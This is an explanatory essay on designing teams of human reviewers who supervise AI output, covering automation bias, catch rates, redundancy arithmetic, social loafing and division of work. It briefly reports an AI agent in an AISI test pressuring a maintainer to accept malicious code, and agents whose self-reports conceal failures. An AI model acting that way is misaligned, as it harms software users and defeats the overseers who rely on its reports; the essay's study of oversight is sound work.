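# Designing teams of human reviewers who supervise AI systems: dividing the work, cross-checking and handing over

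## How human reviewers miss errors in AI output

Human review of AI output means having a person check what an AI system has produced, or is about to do, before anyone relies on it. A programmer may read code that a model wrote. An office worker may have to click "approve" before an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, takes its next action. Both are reviewers, who can accept, correct, stop or escalate the system's outputs or actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act makes such oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems. The evidence on whether reviewers actually find the errors is fairly discouraging.

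### What reviewers do today

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless and deserve approval, so a better measure of review is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer or team flags. To measure it, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%.

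The catch rate was low even early in a session, at about 17%, and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't destroy anything of theirs, so a careful engineer on a live system may well do better. Some of the decline could come from differences between testers, since those who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

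Google says that AI now generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it (The Decoder, *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague usually reads before they are merged. The developers worked at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling output with AI. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Automated reviewers came to cover more of the changes than people did, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without a comment.

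Yet the rates of later reverts and fixes stayed flat. Perhaps the code was good, or the automated reviewers caught what people no longer did. Some errors may also not have surfaced yet. A wrong output that passes every reviewer is called an escape, and a team learns of one only when something goes wrong later or someone looks for it.

Review of public code is similarly sparse. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, of which 61% have no recorded review. Some of these may still have been read, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record. But agents wrote 72% of the review comments in the sample, so a recorded review may not have involved a person.

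Doctors who read medical images alongside AI are better placed to catch its errors because they can examine the scan themselves. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee MRI scans. Their accuracy was 87.2% without AI and 96.4% with it, so AI cut their errors by more than two thirds. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias.

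### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the two kinds of error it most often causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the software marks nothing on a knee scan, and the clinician overlooks a visible tear. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong machine output despite contradicting information. For example, the clinician reports a tear because the software marked one, although the scan plainly shows an intact ligament. The testers who approved a dangerous command made something close to a commission error, since the text of the command was in front of them.

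The bias is older than current AI. Kahn and colleagues describe how 736 people who ran UK Post Office branches were wrongly prosecuted for embezzlement because of a faulty accounting system. Users of the system accepted its figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka tested whether people who miss things with a machine's help would have missed them anyway. In a simple flight simulator, 80 undergraduates each kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 of these events over eight trials, each a little more than eight minutes long. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid was fallible and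 that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the events, so both groups had only their instruments to go by for those six.

Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the six events, according to the report, and students with it to 65%. The second figure looks like a slip. The report also gives average misses of 0.18 out of six without the aid and 2.44 with it, which would make the correct responses 97% and 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), an account of the version that Skitka and two colleagues published in 1999, likewise gives misses of 3% and 41%. The 65% may have come from another part of the results. On six further events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, which is 65%. With either figure, students missed far more of the same events when the aid was supposed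 to announce them.

Overconfidence in the aid does not seem to explain this. The students guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still relied on it to watch for events. Those who missed more events tended to agree that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

The aided students also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students, because the aid was usually right. An employer who looked only at the totals would have correctly concluded that the aid helped, but would have missed that the errors were concentrated in the cases where the aid failed, which are the cases organisations hire reviewers to catch.

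Students pressing buttons are doing a different task from engineers reading code, but professionals make similar errors. Aviation Today reports that in simulated flights nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they said afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In Skitka's next experiment, two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone.

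The exact percentages carry over poorly to AI review, because the students' task was easier in one way and harder in another. They had accurate gauges in view the whole time, whereas someone checking a model's summary of a contract has to work out the right answer from the contract itself, which is slower and leaves more room for doubt. But the students also had to attend to a joystick, while a reviewer can, at least in principle, give the output full attention. The direction of the effect does seem to carry over, as the knee scans and the permission prompts also suggest.

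### Rare errors and fluent output

Most outputs of a good AI system are correct, which makes the wrong ones harder to find. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 95% of the time and finishes early, while a careful reviewer spends most of the day confirming that outputs are correct. Everyday work does little to correct a reviewer who has stopped reading, because a missed error looks the same as a correct approval until it causes damage.

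Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve when an agent repeatedly needs their approval to continue. They add that an agent's reasoning, tool use and intermediate results accumulate faster than a person can follow them, and that long use of AI may erode the skills that review requires. Their position paper draws mostly on other people's research, so it does not establish how large these effects are. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is consistent with approval fatigue.

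Reviewers lose attention faster on some kinds of decision than on others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a single action but 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because plans are partly a matter of taste and a rejected plan need not contain an error. Still, the gap suggests that people keep reading when a decision seems worth making, and that a long run of small, nearly always harmless requests is a poor use of their attention.

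People who are unsure of something often show it in their drafts by writing vaguely, leaving a gap or admitting the doubt. A language model can produce the same smooth, confident prose whether its facts are right or invented, so a reviewer who relies on such hints will miss errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the fluency of ChatGPT's answers, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

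Experienced developers also take shortcuts. Some assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct once it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on single parts of a program. These habits are sensible when time is short, but an agent may not follow its plan, and unit tests can only catch the faults that somebody thought to test for. Reviewers also can't safely rely on an agent's report on its own work instead of checking its actions and code, since such reports sometimes conceal failures.

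In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was running a cybersecurity test when an AI agent tried to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer caught the code and refused it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

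### A worked case

To illustrate the choices in designing a review team, suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day and 50 of them are wrong. One reviewer checks them all with a catch rate of 70%, and therefore catches 35 of the wrong outputs and misses 15. The reviewer also raises false alarms by flagging 5% of the 950 correct outputs as wrong, an average of 47.5 a day. These numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and don't come from a study.

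| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 35 (caught) | 15 (escapes) | 50 |
| Correct outputs | 47.5 (false alarms) | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 82.5 | 917.5 | 1,000 |

The reviewer is worth having because review cuts the share of wrong outputs among those people go on to use from 5% to about 1.6% (15 in 917.5). But only 35 of the 82.5 outputs flagged each day, about 42%, are wrong. The reviewer misjudges just one correct output in twenty, but there are nineteen correct outputs for every wrong one, so false alarms outnumber errors caught.

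This problem gets worse as errors become rarer. If the system improved until only 10 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, and the reviewer stayed as good as before, the reviewer would catch 7 errors a day and raise 49.5 false alarms. About one flag in eight would be right. People who act on the flags could reasonably start to take them less seriously, and a reviewer who keeps hearing that a flag was mistaken may begin to flag fewer outputs.

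A catch rate of 70% is also optimistic compared with some of the measurements above. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the same reviewer would catch about 7 of the 50 wrong outputs and miss 43. A person who checks 1,000 outputs in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. That may be enough for a permission prompt, but hardly for a pull request or a scan.

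## Deciding whether to add a second reviewer

The reviewer in the worked case lets 15 wrong outputs through on an average day, and the obvious remedy is to have a second person check the same outputs. Whether that is worth paying for depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how people behave when they know someone else is also checking.

### The arithmetic of a second check

If an output counts as caught when either reviewer flags it, a wrong output escapes only if both reviewers miss it. Each reviewer misses a share q of wrong outputs, which is 0.3 in the worked case. If the misses are independent, so that one reviewer's miss makes the other's no more likely, both reviewers miss q × q, or 9%, of wrong outputs, and the pair catches 91%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, uses the same figures to explain why two radiologists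 often read the same mammogram. A third independent reader would raise the catch rate to 97.3%.

Reviewers seldom miss errors independently, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. The miss correlation, r, measures how strongly two reviewers tend to miss the same errors. It is zero when their misses are independent and one when they miss exactly the same errors.

To bring r into the calculation, score each wrong output 1 for a reviewer who misses it and 0 for a reviewer who catches it. Each reviewer's scores then have an average of q and a variance of q(1 − q). The covariance of the two sets of scores is the share of errors that both miss, minus q². A correlation is the covariance divided by the variance (when both variances are equal, as here), so

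share missed by both = q² + r·q(1 − q).

With r = 0.4, both reviewers miss 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.174 of the errors, so the pair catches 82.6%. The 0.4 is an assumption, like the other numbers in the worked case, but a correlation of that size can arise without any contact between the reviewers. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer, working alone, catches 99% of the easy ones and 41% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. Together they miss almost none of the easy errors but about 35% of the hard ones, which is 17.4% of all errors. A plausible but invented citation might be a hard error, since neither reviewer would notice anything odd without looking it up.

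The calculations so far assume that each reviewer has the same catch rate with a partner as alone. If sharing the work makes each reviewer catch 25% fewer errors, a loss that researchers in Berlin measured in an experiment described below, each reviewer's catch rate falls from 70% to 52.5%. With r = 0.4, the pair then catches 67.5% of errors, less than one reviewer working alone.

| | Each reviewer catches | Together they catch | Escapes a day, out of 50 |
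|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | n/a | 15 |
| Two, r = 0 | 70% | 91% | 4.5 |
| Two, r = 0.4 | 70% | 82.6% | 8.7 |
| Two, r = 0, each catching 25% fewer | 52.5% | 77.4% | 11.3 |
| Two, r = 0.4, each catching 25% fewer | 52.5% | 67.5% | 16.3 |

A second reviewer adds nothing if both reviewers slacken enough. When their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), the pair does no better than one reviewer working alone, who catches 70% of errors, if q² = 0.3, where q is the share of errors each misses. Each then misses about 55% of errors and catches 45%, about 35% fewer than they would catch alone. With r = 0.4, catching 21% fewer is enough.

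The better the reviewers, the less they can slacken before a second one adds nothing. If each would catch 90% alone, the gain disappears once working as a pair lowers each one's catch rate by 24%, to about 68%, even when their misses are independent. At 13.6%, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, each one's rate would have to fall by about 48%. Two such testers working independently would catch about 25% of the dangerous commands, nearly double what one catches. An employer with reviewers like that should probably find out why one person misses so much before hiring another.

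### Two-person crews in a flight simulator

Skitka tested whether a second person helps, using the same simple flight simulator and fallible aid as in the experiment on single students. The 144 students formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews, and each crew flew four simulated flights. Each crew had six chances to make an omission error, when the aid failed to announce an event, and six to make a commission error, when the aid gave a wrong instruction.

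In each pair, the pilot steered with the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot worked through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Skitka told both of them that they were responsible for monitoring events and didn't assign the map or the gauges to either one, so each could suppose that the other was watching. The co-pilot had to monitor while multiplying, and after noticing an event still had to get the pilot to act.

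Skitka also varied the training. Some crews were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and others were told that they had to. The remaining crews were told that they had to check and were also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of all crews, the screen showed the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

On average there were 1.85 omission errors out of a possible six, and 3.25 commission errors. Neither a second person, the "Verify" prompt nor the order to verify made a significant difference to either number. Teaching people about the two types of error cut commission errors to 2.59, against 3.84 with the ordinary training and 3.31 with the order alone, but left omission errors unchanged. Students taught about the errors still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, so this training is a partial remedy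 at best, and other kinds of training may do more.

The training may have helped with only one type of error because people can check a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to look for an event that the aid fails to announce. The "Verify" prompt appeared only beside instructions, so it couldn't have directed anyone to the events that the aid missed. Similarly, requiring reviewers to verify every problem a model flags in a contract won't lead them to a clause that the model overlooked.

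The experiment could easily have missed an improvement of half an omission error from adding a second person. Omission errors varied between crews with a standard deviation of 1.81, so 48 crews of each kind are enough to estimate the difference between pairs and single students only to within about 0.7 of an error either way. If the two people in each pair had monitored independently, pairs would have made over one omission error fewer than single students, and the experiment would very probably have detected that difference.

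Mosier and colleagues published a parallel study of professional pilots flying in crews of two in 2001. According to Skitka, automation bias remained a problem in those crews too. But no pilots flew alone for comparison, so the study can't show by itself how much the second pilot added.

A co-pilot doing sums is a fair stand-in for a programmer who is the second approver on a colleague's pull request while trying to finish other work, but a poor one for someone whose whole job is to review. The simulator also allowed only seconds for each response, whereas a person reading a draft can usually reread it.

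### Social loafing

Skitka counted errors but not how often each student looked at the gauges, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the students in pairs tried less hard. Psychologists have found that people often put less effort into a task because others share responsibility for it, an effect called social loafing. People pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too, and clap more quietly in a group. Social loafing also affects attention. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

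One explanation, from Karau and Williams (1993), is that people put effort into a shared task only to the extent that they expect it to affect a result they care about. Careful reading seldom changes the outcome if a colleague will probably catch the error anyway, and a careless reader faces no consequences if nobody can tell who missed it. Cymek lists the conditions that make loafing worse: nobody can assess each person's contribution, the partner is good at the task, and the contributions duplicate each other, as they do by design when a second reviewer repeats the first one's check.

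Working with others can also make people work harder. People often do better on simple, well-practised tasks when others are present, and some try to make up for a weak partner. So loafing is a risk to design against, but how large it is depends on how the reviewers' work is arranged.

People may loaf for sensible reasons. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, sets out a model in which each member of a team decides how carefully to check. Checking costs effort, and if an error gets past everyone, every member is punished. As the team grows, each member checks less carefully, because the others make it less likely that any one person's effort will matter. Whether the team as a whole becomes more reliable depends on how the cost of checking, c(q), rises as a person tries to push the miss rate q down. Escapes become rarer with more members only if

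|q·c″(q) / c′(q)| > 1.

A larger team is more reliable only if the benefit reviewers get from each further cut in effort shrinks quickly. If it shrinks slowly, they keep cutting back until the larger team is less reliable than the smaller one.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a simple model of checking as a steady search. The chance of still not having found an error after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one, so reducing the miss rate to q takes −κ·ln q minutes. If the cost of checking is proportional to the time, the expression in Cheng's condition equals exactly 1, the boundary at which adding a person changes nothing. Two reviewers who split the work evenly each spend half the time that one would have spent alone. In the worked case, each would catch 45% of errors and together they would catch 70%, the same share as one reviewer working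 for the full time.

This is the same 35% loss at which the gain vanished earlier, and it can fairly naturally be read as two people splitting one person's effort. Neither author has tested their model on human reviewers, and Cheng's calculation leaves out that real people also care about doing the job properly.

### The Berlin experiments

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured loafing directly by counting how often people checked an automated system. The 36 participants, nearly all students, spent about 48 minutes on three tasks modelled on the control room of a chemical plant: ordering chemicals, exchanging coolant, and monitoring a system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two raw data readings.

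Some participants worked alone. The others believed that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same chambers, and that only the pair's joint performance would count. Partitions kept partners from seeing each other's screens, and they were not allowed to talk.

People with a partner fully checked an average of 84.6 of the 144 diagnoses, about a quarter fewer than the 112.3 checked by people working alone. The gap widened during the session, as people working alone began to check slightly more and those with partners slightly less.

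The pairs checked 125.0 diagnoses, counting a diagnosis as checked if either partner had checked it, compared with 112.3 for solo participants. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), but with so few participants the result is better read as a small gain of uncertain size than as proof of no gain. If two people had each checked as many diagnoses as a solo participant, and the ones they left unchecked were independent, together they would have covered about 137. The pairs therefore achieved about half of the extra coverage that a second person might have brought.

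The automated system never failed in that experiment, so the experiment could not show whether people who checked less also found fewer failures. Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), reports two experiments in which the system did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team to be evaluated found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined performance was no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs found more failures than individuals.

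That result is encouraging because individual feedback costs much less than another reviewer. To provide it in AI review, a team would need to record each person's verdicts separately, have some way of finding what each person missed, and tell them. However, the participants were in a laboratory for a single session, and expecting feedback once may work better than receiving it every week for a year.

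Pairs have done better in more recent work. Cymek had people search simulated mammograms for a rare target, a letter E in a noisy image. In the first of two experiments, the second person in each pair inspected the images after the first and could not see the first person's marks. The people in pairs showed no sign of loafing, although they too had heard that only the team's result would count. Pairs found 70.9% of the targets, while people working alone found 39.8%. The formula for independent misses predicts 63.7% for two people with that catch rate (the paper gives 64.9%, apparently a slip). The pairs exceeded this prediction because their members happened to do somewhat better individually than the people working alone. The members' individual catch rates and the pairs' combined result imply a miss correlation of only about 0.07.

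AI errors are unlikely to be that independent. Every target in Cymek's images was the same letter at different angles, whereas the errors in a batch of AI-written code may range from a misspelled name to a subtle security flaw. The pairs also took about 15 seconds in total on each image, compared with 8 for one person, so some of their advantage may have come from the extra time.

Cymek suggests that people loaf more when other tasks compete for their attention, as they did in the chemical plant's control room but not in the image search. A developer who reviews between other jobs is closer to the control room case. Cymek also describes a laboratory study in which people checking a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but did not slacken after a less reliable one.

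### When more checkers make things worse

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could increase the risks they were supposed to reduce. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) names three mechanisms in Sagan's argument.

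Common-mode error is a single cause that defeats several safeguards at once. For example, two reviewers who both rely on the model's summary of its changes can both miss whatever the summary leaves out. Social shirking is another name for social loafing. Overcompensation means taking more risk because the safeguards seem strong. For example, a company might hire a second reviewer and then feel safe letting an agent work directly on its customer database.

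Sagan also gave an example, described by Cymek and colleagues, in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. A crew of two or three still does better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. If the loss in the worked case is 15 percentage points per added person and reviewers miss errors independently, two reviewers would catch 79.8% of errors, three 78.4% and four 68.4%, which is slightly fewer than one reviewer would catch alone.

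The 15% is an illustrative assumption. Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a generic security system, and the results supported two of them. A simulation can show that an argument is internally consistent, but not how often the problem occurs in real organisations.

Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, objects that some protections require a larger force. A small force may not have enough guards for a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone where one traitor could cause a catastrophe. Such rules are routine for nuclear weapons. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent's irreversible actions, such as deleting records or releasing code to the public. Requiring two approvals for such actions can stop one careless, bribed or impersonated reviewer from letting a harmful action through, a benefit that the calculation of catch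 rates leaves out.

Removing a hazard, or making it much less likely, is often better than having either one reviewer or two watch for it. Marais, Dulac and Leveson (2004), in *Beyond Normal Accidents*, recommend this approach and rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways of making a system safe. For example, denying an agent permission to delete a database removes the need for two people to watch for deletions. The advice is less applicable to a misread scan or a wrong figure in a report, where the hazard is an error in the output the system exists to produce.

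### What each extra error costs to catch

If checking an output properly takes three minutes, the 1,000 outputs a day take 50 hours to check, so the worked case needs six or seven reviewers instead of one, each checking a different share. This first check catches 35 errors, which is about 1.4 hours of checking per error. A second check of everything would take another 50 hours.

If the two reviewers' misses are independent, the second check catches 10.5 errors a day that the first one missed, at about 4.8 hours per extra error. If their misses are correlated at r = 0.4, it catches only 6.3 more, at 7.9 hours each. If each reviewer also catches 25% fewer errors because the work is shared, the company pays for 50 more hours a day and catches slightly fewer errors than it did with one reviewer.

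Catching each extra error takes more reviewing time as the AI system improves. If only 10 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, the second check would still take 50 hours but would catch at most 2.1 extra errors, at nearly 24 hours each. With r = 0.4, each would take about 40 hours.

These figures also give a threshold for deciding whether to add a second check. For AI tools that save time but let more errors through, Lijo calculates a "break-even defect cost" by dividing the time saved per task by the extra errors per task. Skipping the second check saves three minutes per output and lets through 0.0105 extra errors per output, so the threshold is about 286 minutes, or 4.8 hours again. A second check is worth its time if an error that gets through would take longer than that to put right. A wrong date in an internal memo will rarely reach that threshold, but a wrong drug dose plainly can, although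 its harm is hard to express in hours of work.

The calculation leaves out false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the 950 correct outputs, and these mistakes are also independent, adding a second reviewer raises false alarms from 47.5 to about 93 a day. If each takes three minutes to settle, the time spent per extra error caught rises from 4.8 hours to about 5.0. The burden is much greater if every flag stops urgent work or sends a patient for another scan.

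An employer can reduce the reviewer time spent per extra error caught by checking only some outputs twice. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 outputs contain half of the errors, perhaps because they deal with unfamiliar contracts, and that staff can identify them in advance. A second check of those 200 takes 10 hours and catches 5.25 extra errors if the two reviewers' misses are independent, or 1.9 hours per extra error.

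Another option is to give the same reviewer six minutes per output instead of three. In Lijo's model of checking as a steady search, doubling the time raises the catch rate from 70% to 91%, the same as two independent reviewers spending three minutes each. A lone reviewer also can't slack off and rely on a partner. People probably gain less from the extra time than the model predicts, since someone who has misunderstood a contract is likely to misunderstand it again on rereading. A second reviewer has the clearest advantage when they know something the first does not, such as the law behind the contract, and so tend to miss different errors.

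## Dividing the work among reviewers

Two reviewers help most when they miss different errors, which depends partly on how they divide the work. Both can check every output, or each can take half. They can also look for different types of error, or one can run the AI system while the other watches. Each arrangement leaves different errors that neither reviewer is likely to catch.

### Both reviewers check everything

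If both reviewers check everything, an error goes uncaught only if both miss it. The team doesn't need to know in advance where errors are likely, and if one reviewer is ill, the other still covers all the outputs. However, the team has to check every output twice.

This arrangement gives the most room for social loafing, where people put in less effort because others share the work. A manager can look for this in the records. A reviewer who spends much less time on shared outputs than on solo ones is probably relying on a colleague. If two reviewers always flag the same outputs, the pattern is harder to interpret, because two careful people will both catch the easy errors.

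### Each reviewer takes half of the outputs

In the worked case, a check takes three minutes, so two reviewers who each check the same 1,000 outputs spend 100 hours in total. If they take 500 each, they can spend six minutes on each output in the same total time. But only one person then sees each output, so splitting the work catches more errors only if one reviewer catches more in six minutes than two reviewers catch between them in three minutes each.

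If the two reviewers' misses are independent, a lone reviewer does better than the pair only if spending six minutes instead of three raises their catch rate from 70% to more than 91%, which is a large increase. If the misses have a correlation of 0.4, the lone reviewer has to catch more than 82.6% of errors. If sharing the work also makes each reviewer catch 25% fewer errors, the pair catches only 67.5%, so assigning each item to one reviewer is better even if the extra three minutes don't help.

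Whether extra time helps depends on why reviewers miss errors. In the earlier example, the correlation of 0.4 arose because each reviewer caught 99% of the easy errors but only 41% of the hard ones. To reach 82.6% overall, a longer check would have to raise the catch rate on hard errors to about 66%. That seems feasible for invented citations, which anyone can detect by looking them up, but much less feasible for mistakes about a law the reviewer doesn't know.

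Splitting also produces about half as many false alarms, because only one person can wrongly flag each correct output. So if the two arrangements catch the same number of errors, splitting is the better choice.

None of these roles covers errors that show only when someone compares outputs. For example, two contracts may each look fine alone but promise the same exclusive rights to different customers. Software has a similar problem. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. One interviewee's team had several interdependent changes under way at once, so nobody could know what merging one of them would do.

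A typical sign of this gap is that one reviewer rejects a mistake that the other accepts. Such differences are easier to interpret when outputs are assigned at random, because both reviewers get roughly the same mix. Assigning outputs by subject makes better use of reviewers' knowledge, but one reviewer may then flag more outputs simply because their subject produces more errors.

### Each reviewer looks for different errors

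Suppose a lawyer and an accountant both review AI-written contracts in which half of the errors are legal and half are wrong figures. The lawyer catches 90% of the legal errors and 30% of the wrong figures, and the accountant does the reverse. Alone, each catches only 60% of the errors on average.

A legal error goes undetected only if the lawyer misses it (10%) and the accountant misses it too (70%). If those misses are independent, 7% of legal errors go undetected. The same holds for wrong figures, so together they catch 93% of all errors.

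| Pair of reviewers | Each catches, on average | Legal errors caught | Wrong figures caught | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer and an accountant | 60% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Two generalists, who catch 60% of each type | 60% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Two lawyers | 60% | 99% | 51% | 75% |

The three pairs have the same average catch rate and differ only in their miss correlation, which is about −0.38 for the lawyer and the accountant, zero for the generalists and about 0.38 for the two lawyers. An employer who hires the two people with the best overall scores could easily end up with two lawyers.

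The pair still catches 90% of errors even if the accountant misses every legal error that the lawyer misses, and the lawyer misses every wrong figure that the accountant misses. Real reviewers may differ less than these two, so a team should find out how many errors of each type each person catches before it counts on a gain from pairing them.

Specialists can miss errors that are on neither person's list. Suppose a tenth of the errors are of a third type, such as a missing clause, and each specialist would catch 30% of those when looking for them. If both check only for the errors on their own lists, they catch 81% of all errors. If they also report anything else they notice, they catch about 89%. A gap between the lists shows up as repeated missed errors of the same type, which the lawyer and the accountant each thought were the other's job. One reviewer should therefore be explicitly responsible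 for "anything else".

This division takes as much reviewing time as full duplication if both specialists read every output from start to finish. It takes less if the accountant can go straight to the pages with figures, but then the accountant will catch fewer of the legal errors.

### One person acts and another monitors

In a two-pilot airliner, one pilot flies and the other monitors. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the path, the instruments and the other pilot's actions, usually handles the radio, and speaks up when something departs from the plan. The captain and the first officer commonly take turns flying, and the captain stays in command in either role.

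A team that supervises an AI agent can work in the same way. One person gives the agent its instructions and approves its steps, while the other watches the log of what it does. The monitor has less reason to want the task finished. The monitor can also step in within seconds to stop a mistake, such as deleting the wrong records, that a review of the finished work would catch too late.

Monitors have little to do most of the time, so they tend to end up with other work. The co-pilots in Skitka's simulator had to do arithmetic, and they had no instruments assigned to them and no buttons of their own. Someone monitoring an AI agent should have specific things to watch for, no competing task, and a stop button that works without the operator's consent.

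The usual evidence of failed monitoring is a log in which a problem is visible for several minutes before anyone mentions it. A monitor who hasn't questioned anything for months may be watching a very reliable system or may have stopped paying attention. Assigning a second person as monitor occupies them for as long as the agent runs, so it makes most sense for short, risky jobs such as moving a customer database.

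### One named person owns each output

Under any of these arrangements, one named person should own each output. The owner makes sure the review happens and answers for the verdict, even when others do some of the checking. Without an owner, a request to a group may sit unread because of the bystander effect, in which each person assumes that somebody else will take it.

Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested a remedy at Meta, where programmers often ask a whole team to review a change instead of one person. In an experiment covering 12,500 programmers, when a change had only a team assigned, software picked one reviewer at random from the three it rated most suitable. Changes spent 11.6% less time in review, and the researchers found no sign that reviewers rushed. Meta then adopted the method for all changes assigned only to a team.

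The experiment showed that naming someone gets the work started sooner, but it didn't measure how many errors the reviewers caught, so it supports named ownership only in part. The Berlin result on individual feedback is better evidence on catch rates, and a team can give that feedback only if it knows which reviewer gave each verdict.

The owner also has to know the subject. In another experiment at Meta, Rigby and colleagues tried to spread the load by recommending reviewers who had less work. Programmers accepted a suggested reviewer who had reasonable expertise, but otherwise looked further down the list for someone more experienced. An automatic rota that ignores expertise would probably meet the same justified resistance.

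The person who asked the AI for the work remains responsible for it, even when someone else owns the review. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers, and of those who could compare with the time before AI tools, 49% said authors are now more often unable to explain or justify their own changes, while 26% said this happens less often. Some interviewees felt they were coaching an AI agent through a colleague who merely passed their comments along.

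The survey also asked which remedies helped most, apart from AI review itself. The most popular was expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them, which 27% of respondents put in their top two. These are opinions, not measurements, but the logic is sound because the author knows what the change is for and can catch some errors before they take up anyone else's time.

### When the volume rises

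A division of work that suits 1,000 outputs a day can fail at 3,000, often without anyone deciding to change how the work is divided. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers' coverage rose from about 19% of changes to about 84%.

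People reviewed more changes, but a smaller share of the total. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number with a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, and the number with any human review rose from 89 to about 211. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

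In the worked case, the team has 3,100 outputs a day and 75 hours of reviewing time, one and a half times the original 50. Split evenly, that time allows about 87 seconds per output, and in Lijo's model of checking as a steady search, reviewers would catch 44% of the errors. If they instead spent the usual three minutes on each output, choosing outputs at random, they would get through 1,500 and catch only 34% of all errors.

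They can catch more errors if they know which outputs are likely to contain them. If a fifth of the outputs contain half of the errors, spending three minutes on each of those and about 64 seconds on each of the rest raises the catch rate to 52%. The model overestimates how many errors very short checks catch, since nobody can understand an unfamiliar contract in 64 seconds. The team might catch more by leaving the safest outputs unread and spending the time on the others.

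He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. Otherwise reviewers make these decisions separately. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 57% of respondents had become more selective about which parts of a change they look at, and 30% reviewed changes to a smaller part of the code than before. Each choice is sensible for someone with too much to read, but if several people drop the same old and unpopular part of the code, it is left with no reviewer without anyone having decided that it should be.

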